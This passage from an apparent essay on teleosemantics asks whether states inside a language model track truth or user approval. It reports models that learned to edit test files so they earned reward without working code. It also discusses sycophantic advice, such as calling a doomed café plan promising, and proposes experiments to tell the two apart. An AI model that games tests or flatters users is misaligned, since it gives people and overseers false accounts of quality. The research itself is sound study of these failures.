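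For code, the reply works well as long as the model can't tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research rewarded them for passing tests. On one measure of coding style, this training increased the gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. By editing the tests, the models could earn the reward whether or not the program worked. Developers can protect the files, and then a state that helps the model write working code can acquire a function that concerns what the program does.

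The reply is much weaker when applied to advice. Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job and open a café. No program can grade the answer. In two years she may know how the café did, but she won't know how the job would have gone, and the developer will probably never hear what happened.

### Pleasing people by getting things right

Even a model that aims at approval may need to track the truth to get it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares this with evolution, which favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes and still produced creatures that track the truth, at least in some domains. For example, if lying about the capital of Spain annoys people, a model that aims to please them needs to keep track of the correct answer.

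This is convincing for code, because users run it. They won't approve of a program that crashes just because the model compliments them, so the model has to track whether the program works to earn their approval. But users may never notice a security flaw, in which case avoiding it earns the model no extra approval.

In the café example, the most useful fact for winning approval is that the user hopes to hear yes. A model can detect this from how she writes without having any information about local demand for coffee. Her hopes are part of the world, so a state of the model that tracks them can have content, but she didn't ask about them. The reply is therefore only as good as people's ability to find out that an answer is bad before they rate it.

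A state may also have more than one function. It might persist both because it leads to correct answers and because it leads to answers people like. In coding, the correct answer is usually also the one people like, but in advice it may not be. If the model pleases someone by calling their hopeless plan for a café promising, the state has served the second function but not the first, and there may be no single answer under teleosemantics to whether it misrepresented the plan.

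Occasional checks can give a state the function of tracking the truth, provided that they determine whether training keeps that state. We therefore can't tell which function a state has by counting how often it served each one. In the example of the missing dates, raters checked only one answer in ten, and in the other nine a made-up date would have pleased them just as much. Yet training favoured copying the date from the record only because of those few checks. Occasional checks might work for advice too, if developers can find even a few cases in which experts know what the right advice was.

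### Separating truth from approval

Researchers could test whether a state tracks truth or approval by varying the two independently. Take the statement "Your plan ends on 1 March." They could change the account record to make it true or false, and change the customer's message so that she hopes it is true or hopes it isn't. Let a₁₀ be the state's average strength when the statement is true but unwelcome, a₀₁ its strength when the statement is false but welcome, and so on. Then

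truth effect = ½[(a₁₁ + a₁₀) − (a₀₁ + a₀₀)]

approval effect = ½[(a₁₁ + a₀₁) − (a₁₀ + a₀₀)]

A state that tracks only the truth should show a large truth effect and an approval effect close to zero, and a state that tracks only approval should show the opposite. A state that tracks both might show both effects.

The message should express a hope rather than an opinion. A customer who writes "I think it's 1 March" may have read the date in an email, so a model that agrees with her could be treating her opinion as evidence. Researchers could vary the customer's evidence separately, by having some customers mention the email and others admit they are guessing.

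They would then have to change the state to find out whether it affects the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took a model's internal activity on a question with no opinion attached and inserted it while the model processed the same question with a user's opinion added. This reduced sycophancy by 36% in a Llama model and made the answers more accurate. The reverse swap induced sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses similar swaps to locate the parts of a model that carry a user's opinion when the model gives up a correct answer. But neither kind of swap can show whether the model agrees to please the user or because it treats the user's opinion as evidence, unless the questions are designed to separate the two.

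Højmark and colleagues' method could provide another check. Researchers would teach one copy of the model that graders reward agreement and another that graders reward accuracy. A state that tracks the end date should respond to the record the same way in both copies, even if one copy then tells the customer what she wants to hear.

All this would show what the state tracks now, but applying teleosemantics also requires knowing why training kept it. Researchers could train two identical copies of the model on ratings of the same kinds of conversation, letting only the first copy's raters see the account records. If the state grew stronger only in the first copy, training would have selected it because those raters could check the records. If it grew equally in both, something else must have favoured it, perhaps the raters' liking for definite dates.

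These experiments work for dates because the researchers know the right answer, but nobody knows whether the user should open her café. Researchers could look for a state that tracks truth in factual questions and check whether it is also active when the model gives advice, though it may not be. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Gemma-3-12B represented the two in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B did, so a test that detects flattery about dates might also detect flattery about cafés in one model but miss it in another.
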